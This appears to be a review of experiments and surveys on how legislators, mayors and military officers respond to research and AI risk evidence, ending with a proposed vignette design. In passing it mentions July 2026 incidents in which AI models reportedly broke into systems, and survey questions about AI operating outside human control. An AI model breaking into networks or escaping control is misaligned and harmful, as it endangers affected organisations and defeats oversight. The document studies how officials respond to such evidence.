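The experiment took place in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For many legislators, the think tank's email may have been one of the first they had received about AI policy. By 2026 they had dealt with several years of AI bills and lobbying. If offices with the least experience were the most curious, the same emails would probably have a smaller effect now. The lack of a party difference may not have lasted either. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025), which also draws on a survey of state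 legislators, recounts how early AI policymaking appeared bipartisan. Repeating the experiment would be cheap, and a new version could send some offices an account of the July 2026 break-ins and others the test results for the models involved.

### Information that nobody opens

Foreign policy leaders misjudge what the public wants, and legislators misjudge their own constituents. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) ran two field experiments to test whether good polling would correct legislators' errors. They used a large 2016 survey to build an online dashboard of constituents' opinions and invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at it. Despite extensive outreach, 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

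*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) concludes that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion. Legislators may also have left the dashboard unopened because they thought they already knew their districts, distrusted a university's data or took the invitation for junk mail. The accuracy finding is weaker evidence than the access figures because it depends on the people who opened the dashboard, a few hundred at most.

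Low take-up also makes an experiment much less sensitive. Legislators who open a dashboard are probably unusual, so the researcher can't simply compare them with those who don't. The fair comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited. If a share $c$ of the invited group receives the information, and the invitation has no effect on the rest, then

$$\text{effect of being invited} = c \times \text{effect on those who receive the information}$$

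If the dashboard made a legislator's estimates 10 points more accurate, the average gain in the invited group would be 1.1 points at the first study's 11% take-up and 0.23 points at the second's 2.3%. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows in proportion to $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the take-up rate, so the first study needed about 83 times as many people as one in which everybody looked, and the second about 1,900 times as many. The country has fewer than 8,000 state legislators, so emailing them a poll on AI is unlikely to show whether polls matter, but presenting it at a meeting they already attend might.

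### Briefings in person

All 76 lawmakers in Zelizer's experiment agreed to meet him, and he briefed 74 of them in person. He spent two years in the legislature of a Southern state that he doesn't name, working as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal powers. He prepared briefings on sixteen bills that would help veterans. For each of the 76 members, out of a house of 99, he picked four bills at random to explain in a private meeting. He also gave them a written report on each bill that set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One bill would have let student officer cadets keep a public scholarship for longer, at a cost to the state of more than $200,000 a year.

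Because he drew the bills separately for each member, he could compare the same person's behaviour on bills he had and hadn't briefed them on. The experiment covered 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 of which included a briefing. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. After he allowed for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), an increase of about 60% over the rate without a briefing.

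The briefings might have worked only as reminders that the bills existed. Zelizer tested this by looking at bills that reached the floor, which every member must have known about. The effect on those bills was 5.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the others, so awareness probably isn't the whole explanation. But each estimate uses only part of the data, and the true effects could easily differ by several points.

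More persuasive evidence came by accident, from a bill with a drafting error serious enough to provoke opposition from powerful lobbyists. Zelizer's briefings pointed out the error before the sponsor corrected it. Of the members he had not briefed on the bill, 93% voted for it, and those he had briefed were about 17 points less likely to do so. They were also 16 points less likely to cosponsor it, though that difference could more easily be chance. If the briefings had worked only as reminders, they should have raised support for this bill too. Still, Zelizer acknowledges that he picked out this bill after seeing the results, and one of sixteen bills may well show a striking result by chance.

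The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same bills as the sponsor. Among legislators with average similarity to the sponsor, a briefing raised the chance of cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, but it made hardly any difference among those with little in common with the sponsor. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) describes this as polarisation, because information helped members act on leanings they already had. A neutral briefing on AI could also polarise legislators if it persuaded only those already close to supporting a bill.

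Group discussion seems to have worked differently. In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills it had chosen at random. Discussion increased cosponsorship and votes in favour, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer suggests that legislators are normally more wary of a bill from the other party than their own views would justify, and that talking about it removes this extra suspicion. He did not test this explanation directly.

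Zelizer also found that legislators pass information on to their officemates. Combining the first study with a repeat the following year, he estimated that having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as being briefed directly. A briefing can therefore influence more legislators than those who receive it, but if officemates pass the information to the control group, that group will behave more like the briefed group and the measured effect will shrink.

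Veterans' bills are an easy case for influencing lawmakers with information. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, and none of them represented veterans. The legislature was part-time and had few staff, and no standing committee handled veterans' issues. A one-page report has more influence when nobody else is supplying information. AI companies and their critics have both spent heavily on lobbying and elections, so a page about an AI bill would have to compete with many others.

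### Who gives the briefing

Advocacy groups give many of the briefings on AI, so it matters whether legislators discount what advocates tell them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in the same Southern legislature. They randomly assigned 81 members to a briefing from a legislative staffer, a briefing from a citizen advocate, or no briefing. The staffer and the advocate gave the same information about sixteen veterans' bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members.

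Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, 13.5% of the advocate's and 16.3% of those in the control group. These figures exaggerate the staffer's success because, by chance, two popular bills came up more often in his briefings. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer raised support by 4.0 percentage points and the advocate lowered it by 1.2. The 95% interval for the staffer runs from about −2 to 10, so this experiment alone can't show that he had any effect, let alone a larger one than the advocate. The estimate is more believable because it is close to what Zelizer found a year earlier.

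Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northern state, where professional lobbyists for colleges emailed research to about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet their support for student aid or building grants. The research had no detectable effect. But no more than 3.4% of legislators tweeted in any group, and in one experiment nobody did, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

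A study of AI briefings should therefore vary who gives the briefing as well as what it says. Researchers could randomly assign legislators' offices to hear the same test result from the legislature's own research office, a safety group or an AI company. If only the research office's briefings change what legislators do, advocacy groups would do better to train legislative staff than to visit legislators.

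### From research to policy in Brazil

Cosponsoring a bill doesn't by itself change policy. Brazilian mayors can often change policy themselves, which is one reason Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied them in *How Research Affects Policy*. Their two experiments covered 2,150 municipalities. The first measured how much local leaders wanted research and whether they believed it, and the second measured whether they acted on it.

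In the first experiment, 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real trial with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. Each had 100 tickets and named the most they would pay. A computer drew a price at random. If it was no higher than the participant's limit, they paid the drawn price and saw the result. Otherwise they kept their tickets. Participants had no reason to misstate their limit, because it affected whether they bought the result but not its price.

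On average they would pay 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% would pay something. They offered about 9% more for trials with large samples, but no more for trials in Jamaica or Colombia than for trials in the United States. After seeing a result, they gave it about a third of the weight in their new estimate and gave their prior the rest. They changed their estimates more when the trial was larger. But 28% didn't change their estimate, perhaps partly because they could only answer in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

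Unlike Vivalt and Coville in the World Bank experiment, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that people changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad news. But they asked officials only for a best guess, so they couldn't calculate how much each official should have changed their estimate. A rough calculation suggests that the officials responded less to sample size than Bayes' rule requires. The officials were also spending lottery tickets, so their choices show that they were curious, but not that they would spend public money on research.

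The second experiment was run at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in Brasília in 2016. Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what the letters contained and how much they had raised tax payments in earlier trials. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came, though they could have attended other sessions or met other politicians instead.

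Hjort and colleagues checked 15 to 24 months later whether municipalities were sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, its average effect across everyone invited was about 3.8 points (0.379 × 10).

Three findings suggest that the session worked by presenting evidence, rather than by telling mayors that such letters existed or turning their attention to unpaid taxes. A third of the control group already used the letters, so many municipalities knew about them. The session didn't make municipalities more likely to offer financial incentives for paying tax, another common policy. Mayors who attended still thought the letters more effective more than a year later. A bare recommendation might have worked as well, but the experiment had no group that received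 one. The researchers measured adoption by asking municipal staff, so this outcome depends on officials' reports, although it concerns what a municipality did and not what anyone thought.

Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have few organised opponents. Most AI legislation has none of these advantages, and no single person can pass it. The closest AI equivalent to the Brazilian experiment might test a policy that an agency head or mayor can adopt alone, such as requiring companies that sell AI systems to the city to report serious incidents. A researcher could present the evidence for such a rule to a random half of the attendees at a conference, then check purchasing contracts two years later.

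### Randomising the demonstrations lawmakers already see

Lawmakers already see AI demonstrations regularly. CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, shows officials how anyone can use publicly available tools to write phishing emails, clone a voice or invent a news story. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a CivAI event for legislative staff in Sacramento, where presenters made fake images and audio of Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly, with his permission. One example showed false reports that threats had closed polling stations. CivAI has also presented to a working group of lawmakers from several states and to staff of the federal standards agency.

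The only evidence that these events change anything is testimonials. Lowenthal called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". An Arizona official who used CivAI's tool to train election staff reported that more people said they now understood the problem. But people who have just watched a striking demonstration, with the presenter nearby, are likely to say such things. CivAI doesn't promote particular policies, so there is no obvious bill to track as a measure of success.

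Groups that do seek policy changes report more ambitious results. Charbel, the founder of the AI safety training programme ML4Good, wrote on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026 that one employee of the advocacy group ControlAI had persuaded Canadian MPs from several parties to go on record and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. He also counted 39 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He put the doubling time at about five and a half months, but growth from a handful to 39 is only about three doublings in more than three years, so that rate can describe only part of the period. More importantly, there is no comparison group. Members of Congress also saw ChatGPT spread and read about AI in the news during those years, and some would have spoken up without meeting any advocate.

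An advocacy group can use a waiting-list design to run an experiment without keeping half the legislature uninformed for the sake of the study. No group can visit every office at once, so some offices have to wait in any case. If the group draws the order of its visits at random, the offices still waiting become a control group.

Suppose a state house has 120 members in 60 shared office suites. The legislature's research office agrees to host a demonstration in which an AI agent breaks into a mock company network. It draws 30 suites to attend in January and schedules the other 30 for May, after the session's deadline for cosponsoring bills. It draws whole suites so that officemates attend together, and draws separately for suites that lean towards each party so that the groups are politically similar. Before the first demonstration, the researchers publish a list of eight pending AI bills.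 Four deal with hacking or the security of AI systems, and four with other subjects, such as AI in hiring. They then record several outcomes:

- whether each member attended, sent an aide or stayed away
- requests for further information by the end of March
- cosponsorship of the eight bills by the April deadline
- questions about AI that members ask in committee, and any votes
- cosponsorship of bills that have nothing to do with AI, which the demonstration shouldn't affect

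The two sets of AI bills help show what legislators took from the event. If the January group cosponsors more of the security bills but not more of the other AI bills, its members probably used what they saw. If it cosponsors more AI bills of every kind, the demonstration probably made members more interested in AI, or more alarmed by it, without informing them about any particular problem.

Suppose members in the waiting group cosponsor 10% of the eight bills and members who attended in January cosponsor 14%. Each group has 60 members and therefore 480 member-bill pairs, so the totals are 48 and 67 cosponsorships. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 8 points. They aren't, because a keen member will sign several bills and officemates influence each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between pairs from the same suite, the interval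 widens to between about −2.5 and 10.5 points, so one chamber would not show whether attending had an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points, the researchers would need about 640 members, or six chambers of this size.

Even that assumes everyone attends. The earlier experiments show that the required study size depends heavily on how the information reaches officials.

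| Experiment | How officials received the information | Share who received it | Participants needed, compared with full take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Private meeting | 97% | 1.1 times as many |
| Hjort and colleagues | Session at a convention | 38% | 7 times |
| Kalla and Porter, first study | Online dashboard | 11% | 83 times |
| Kalla and Porter, second study | Online dashboard | 2.3% | 1,900 times |

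Offering the demonstration in members' own offices would take more staff time but would probably need far fewer legislators. Larger studies are also possible at the federal level. Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the 116th US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*.

Researchers could also follow Zelizer and randomise the subject of each visit. A presenter could prepare eight topics and show each office two, chosen at random. No office would have to wait, and the experiment would need fewer members because researchers could compare each member's behaviour on topics they had and hadn't seen. The comparison works only if a demonstration on one topic doesn't change views on another. Zelizer found little sign of such spillover between veterans' bills, but a legislator who watches an AI agent break into a network may well become more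 worried about AI-assisted biological attacks too.

A waiting list could also help test whether preparation affects how lawmakers respond to a crisis. Charbel argues that a crisis changes policy only if advocates have already prepared decision-makers to understand what has happened and to trust the people explaining it. If a serious AI incident occurred in March, both groups would hear the same news, but only one would have seen a demonstration. If that group then cosponsored many more security bills than the other, and the gap had been small before the incident, the result would support Charbel's argument. If both groups responded equally, the incident would have been persuasive enough without preparation.

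The design has two weaknesses. Members who know in January that they will see a demonstration in May might put off deciding about AI bills until then, which would make the early group look more responsive than it is. The research office can reduce this problem by inviting each group only a week or two ahead, with the approval of the chamber's leaders, which Zelizer had for his experiments. The comparison also ends when the second group attends, so this version would measure effects over about four months. Hjort and colleagues waited more than a year to see whether mayors had changed their policies. Waiting that long would keep some offices on the waiting list for a whole legislative session or longer, which an advocacy group that considers the risk urgent may not accept.

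## What surveys and experiments show about officials and AI

Most research on how officials view and use AI consists of surveys, which record officials' opinions at one moment, and a smaller number of experiments on decision aids, tools that advise a person who then decides. These experiments test whether soldiers and analysts follow a machine's recommendation. Field experiments on AI policy are rare, and very little of the work on officials randomises what they learn about the dangers of AI to measure whether they change their minds.

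### National security practitioners

Between April and July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners about AI. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

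When the institute asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Part of this disagreement may come from the phrase "outside human control", which could describe either an agent that escapes a test and breaks into a company or an AI system that nobody can ever switch off. Participants didn't equate losing control with disaster. Only 26% gave a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

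The institute also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both this question and the one about the risk of catastrophe. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. Someone who chose "1% to 5%" both times could think the risk is under or over their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most participants think the risk already exceeds their own threshold, but only those 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Another 24% of participants said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

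Participants agreed far more about rules than about probabilities. Nearly all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 67% backed a ban on autonomous cyber operations. People who put the chance of losing control at 15% evidently support some of the same prohibitions as people who put it at 75%. A survey with questions only about rules would not have shown how much they disagree about the danger.

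The results come mostly from people who already work on AI. About 85% of participants dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The institute invited 350 people from its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. A larger sample from the same networks would have the same bias, although a retired general and the institute's chief executive write in the foreword that the sample size guards against bias in either direction.

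The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A funder's known position can affect which questions researchers ask and who agrees to answer them, but it doesn't make the answers wrong. Two of the four authors come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the report mentions no such campaign by that institute.

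The survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face published its account of the break-in by OpenAI's models, so the answers are a useful record of what these practitioners thought before the summer's incidents. Repeating the survey now would show whether their views had changed, but not whether the incidents caused the change.

### Local and state politicians

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected US county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

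Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The rise was larger among Republicans, but fewer Democrats were left to persuade. The share not supporting regulation fell by 44% among Republicans and by 36% among Democrats, so the two parties may have responded similarly to that year's events. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT probably contributed to the rise but cannot rule out other influences.

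Only 30% of these officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, which is a reason to expect new evidence to influence them. But they might not bother to read it, because more than half thought they were unlikely to have to make any AI decisions in the next few years.

In both surveys, Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits and disagreed mainly about policy. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern among state legislators. In their survey, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support expanding the government's own expertise in AI. Overall, 45% supported making companies assess the risks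 of certain AI products, again with no significant difference between the parties. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is a process rule.

The parties may agree less than these results suggest. Only 129 legislative offices took part, about 2% of those invited, and roughly 43 of them were Democratic. With a sample this small, the 95% interval around a difference between the parties can extend about 18 points either way, so a real gap of 10 points could easily be mistaken for agreement. The invitations were also a follow-up to the experiment in which Schiff and Schiff emailed every state legislator about AI, so the offices had recently received information on the subject.

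Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whom they would listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On specific questions, such as AI's ethical effects or its importance for national security, both parties ranked academics equally high. An experiment that names a company as the source of a test result may therefore produce a party difference unrelated to the result.

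Four case studies of state laws suggest that the description of a harm matters too. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that estimate whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Supporters first warned about racial bias, and some opponents denied that it existed. The supporters then argued instead that courts and the public should be able to see how the algorithms work, dropped the requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. In Colorado, a 2021 bill aimed at discrimination by insurance algorithms passed on party lines, while a facial recognition bill won Republican votes the next year. The Colorado bills differed in many ways, including their witnesses. Six academics testified in support of the facial recognition bill, and none testified on the insurance bill. Researchers could separate these influences by randomly varying the harm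 and the witness in an invented bill.

In Canada, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected technology to complement workers and favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups. Politicians were more sceptical of the economic benefits in places that earlier automation had hit hard. They may have learned from seeing those effects, although such places may also elect different kinds of politicians. If officials and voters have different beliefs about how AI affects jobs, a report on job losses could surprise one group and confirm what the other already believed.

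### Predicting how governments would react

In another survey from spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts what would change governments' behaviour. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete. More than 70% of participants thought a serious AI accident would make the world's rules on AI more coherent by 2035, and only 9% thought it would have a minimal effect. Yet their median forecast for the rules' coherence was 29 out of 100. They may have thought a serious accident unlikely, or expected it to improve matters only a little.

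These answers are guesses about how other people would respond to evidence. Kertzer and colleagues found that foreign policy leaders did poorly at a related task, misjudging public opinion on almost every question. The council recruited participants from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and only 12% of those who named their sector worked in national government. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older.

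Expectations about AI also differed by age. Among participants aged 35 to 49, 61% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to remain concentrated among a few developers, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. An official who expects few developers has a reason to think rules could work, because there would be few to regulate. Two officials could therefore accept the same evidence of danger but disagree about a law because one thinks it is unenforceable. A survey on AI risk evidence should probably ask about enforcement too.

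### Advice from a machine

Researchers have run more experiments on AI as a military adviser. Much of the legal and ethical writing on these tools assumes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the aircraft down.

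*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops by accident than when the accident involved only human operators.

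Israeli military personnel reacted to AI in a similar way. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system. The paper covers two experiments on 2,015 people, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

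Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in these experiments and cautions that this is a single study. Participants trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers, but the comparison doesn't show whether they trusted either the right amount. An experiment that compares only the two advisers can't detect whether commanders approve too many strikes regardless of who advises them.

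Researchers need a task with known answers to measure whether trust is justified. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that used such a task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Cadets looked briefly at an aircraft, in some rounds for only seven seconds, and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers also randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested.

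Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the public. This comparison isn't randomised. The cadets were mostly men, took part three years later and had much more experience with AI. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, so the public had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI, but the adjustment can't account for every difference between West Point cadets and the public.

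Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups were equally averse to good advice, rejecting it in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every trial in which the AI was right and the participant kept their original answer. It seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change, since the number of trials in the calculation is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

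The randomised comparisons among the cadets are more reliable. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they read that its testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. So a plain phrase about testing influenced the cadets, at least on a task that took seconds. In the World Bank experiment, by contrast, people seemed to give too little weight to precision expressed as a confidence interval.

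In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in AI in nine imagined wars, which varied in features such as how precise the AI was, who regulated it and how many civilians died. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when it kept some human control and when international rules governed it.

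The AI industry often presents rules as an obstacle to using AI, but these officers seem to have treated outside oversight as a reason to rely on it. However, Lushenko told them the system's precision and the number of deaths as facts. A real commander would have to judge precision from test reports, which are harder to interpret and perhaps written by the company selling the system.

### Trusting a tool and judging a danger

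How far to trust an adviser has an answer that can be worked out from error rates. Suppose an officer identifies aircraft correctly with probability $h$, an AI tool does so with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, the probability that the tool is right is

$$\frac{r(1-h)}{r(1-h)+h(1-r)}$$

If the officer is right 70% of the time and the tool 90% of the time, the tool is right in about 79% of their disagreements. The officer should therefore usually follow the tool, and always refusing to is a measurable mistake.

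Judging whether AI is dangerous requires different information from judging whether to trust its advice. An official has to consider what attackers could do with a model, how it behaves when nobody is checking, and rare failures that a few hundred trials could miss. A single question about "trust in AI" can also fail to capture both judgements. A model that gets better at finding software flaws deserves more trust as an adviser to people defending a network, but it is also more dangerous in the hands of people attacking one.

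Someone who distrusts AI may therefore underestimate its risks. One participant in the practitioners' survey complained that companies' models "fail drastically" in national security settings today. Someone who believes this might reject an AI system's targeting advice and also dismiss a warning that AI could help build a weapon, because they think it doesn't work well enough for either.

The West Point study shows why researchers should measure these attitudes separately. The table gives net agreement with several statements, meaning the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

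| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial uses | 88 | 73 |
| AI is exciting | 80 | 62 |
| AI is more accurate than people | −7 | 27 |
| AI's dangers are worrying | 36 | 16 |
| AI is sinister | −33 | 7 |

The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public, but the two groups had nearly identical overall trust scores of 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average of hopeful and worried answers can stay the same while both become stronger. A researcher who gave officials an alarming test result and measured only their overall trust in AI could therefore conclude that it had no effect, even if it had made them both more impressed and more afraid.

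Over-reliance on AI tools is also a risk. In the 2026 survey, practitioners' greatest concern about using AI in the armed forces was that it would speed up military decisions beyond human command. The decision-aid experiments provide evidence about the risk of over-reliance. A researcher could show the Israeli and West Point results to a random half of a group of defence officials and see whether they became less worried about commanders rubber-stamping a machine's choices. Shereshevsky thinks the rubber-stamp assumption could become conventional wisdom through repetition, so this would be a good test of whether data can change a belief that officials have often heard but seldom seen tested.

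### Evidence about danger

Among these researchers, Schiff and Schiff came closest to running an experiment on AI risk evidence with officials. They emailed state legislators and measured clicks and webinar attendance. Two of the decision-aid studies include parts of such an experiment. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg varied whether an accident involved AI, much as a researcher might vary an incident report. But they asked whether the accident deserved retaliation, and an official can want to punish a rival without thinking that another accident is likely. Kahn and colleagues varied a statement about testing, but measured whether cadets accepted what the adviser told them about an aircraft. Neither team asked participants, before and after showing them the evidence, how likely AI was to cause serious harm.

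Other researchers have tested arguments and information about AI on people outside government. A 2025 survey showed safety arguments to AI experts. In 2026, a conjoint experiment in seven countries covered AI regulation, and Social Change Lab, a research organisation, ran a trial on 3,467 British adults. These studies randomly varied what participants saw or presented them with arguments, which most surveys of officials don't do, but their results may not apply to officials.

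The cheapest way to fill the gap may be to add an experiment to an existing survey of officials. The next survey of local officials could give a random half of participants a short account of the July 2026 break-ins before asking about regulation, and give the others the same account afterwards. With 250 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points in support for regulation. That is smaller than the 18-point rise in support between 2022 and 2023, so they could tell whether a single incident report has an effect close to that size.

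The same addition to the practitioners' survey would achieve less. Their estimates of the chance of losing control varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, so comparing two groups of about 55 people would reliably detect only a shift of 17 points or more. Asking each person for an estimate both before and after the evidence would allow the researchers to detect smaller changes. They would also have to define "outside human control", because after the break-ins some participants might reasonably answer that it has already happened.

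## Writing a vignette about AI risk evidence

If a random half of a group of local officials read about the July 2026 break-ins and then favour regulation more than the other half, the researcher knows the account had an effect but not which part of it mattered. The officials may have reacted to the harm, to the fact that it really happened, or to a company's admission that its own models were responsible. An invented report can separate these explanations because the researcher controls every detail.

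### An invented report

The example report is about a new AI model that could help criminals attack hospitals, a harm that officials can easily picture. The researcher varies eight features of the report, writing two or three levels (possible versions) of each, and a computer randomly picks one level of every feature for each report.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | A test on a copy of a hospital network; a real break-in by an earlier version of the model; a forecast by 30 security specialists who have not tested the model |
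| Source | The company that made the model; a government testing institute; a university team |
| Stated probability | 5%; 20% |
| Precision | A narrow range (4% to 6%, or 17% to 23%); a wide range (1% to 20%, or 5% to 50%) |
| Severity | Criminals publish 100,000 patients' records; criminals halt treatment for a week and about 50 patients die |
| Confirmation | Nobody else has checked the evidence; a second team has checked it and agrees |
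| Cost of acting | A three-month delay costs the company $200 million; it costs $2 billion |
| Rivals | Two rival companies will release similar models this month; both have postponed theirs |

A legislator might read the following version, in which italics mark the parts that vary.

> A large American AI company plans to release a new model in six weeks. *A government testing institute* has sent your committee a report about it. The evidence is *a test in which the model, acting alone, broke into a copy of a hospital group's network*. According to the report, there is a *20%* chance (likely range *5% to 50%*) that criminals will use the model to attack a real hospital group within a year of its release. They would probably *halt treatment for a week, and about 50 patients would die*. *A second team has checked the evidence and agrees with it.* The company could fix the problem in three months,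 but the delay would cost it about *$2 billion*. *Two rival companies will release similar models this month.*

The vignette gives the probability as a number because officials interpret words such as "likely" differently. Severity needs a concrete description for the same reason, and the researcher should test the wording before using it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, revised its severity thresholds after six people completed a draft while explaining their reasoning aloud. A few retired officials could test the vignette in the same way. One might point out that a legislator from a rural district would take "a hospital group" to mean the only hospital nearby.

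Eight features may be too many for busy officials. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 members of the public in seven countries to compare proposals for regulating AI, and varied only three features to keep the comparison manageable. But in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto varied eight features of invented presidential candidates and had each participant compare six pairs. One compromise is to vary four randomly chosen features for each official and keep the other four fixed. That halves the data on each feature, so a study with few participants might do better to drop some features altogether.

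The table allows 576 different reports, and some of them are hard to believe. Thirty specialists who haven't tested a model would be unlikely to agree on a range as narrow as 4% to 6%. Excluding narrow ranges for forecasts leaves 480 reports, but the researcher can then estimate the effect of precision only for tests and break-ins. Hainmueller and colleagues made similar exclusions in an experiment on immigration, where, for example, an invented research scientist always had at least two years of college.

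### A decision for each group

All three groups can read nearly the same report, but each should be asked about a decision its members could face. Legislators could say whether they would call the company's executives to a hearing before the release date, and whether they would vote for a bill that bars any company from releasing such a model until an outside tester approves it. The two answers may differ because calling a hearing commits a legislator to less than a recorded vote does.

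A vignette for regulators needs a sentence about their legal powers, such as "The law lets your agency demand the company's test records or order a delay of up to 90 days." Without it, some would answer based on what they think the law allows instead of the evidence. Regulators could then choose to do nothing, demand the records within ten days, or order the delay. A regulator may demand records because the evidence is imprecise, and order a delay only when it is precise. Averaging the answers into a single "strictness" score could hide both reactions, so the researcher should analyse each option separately.

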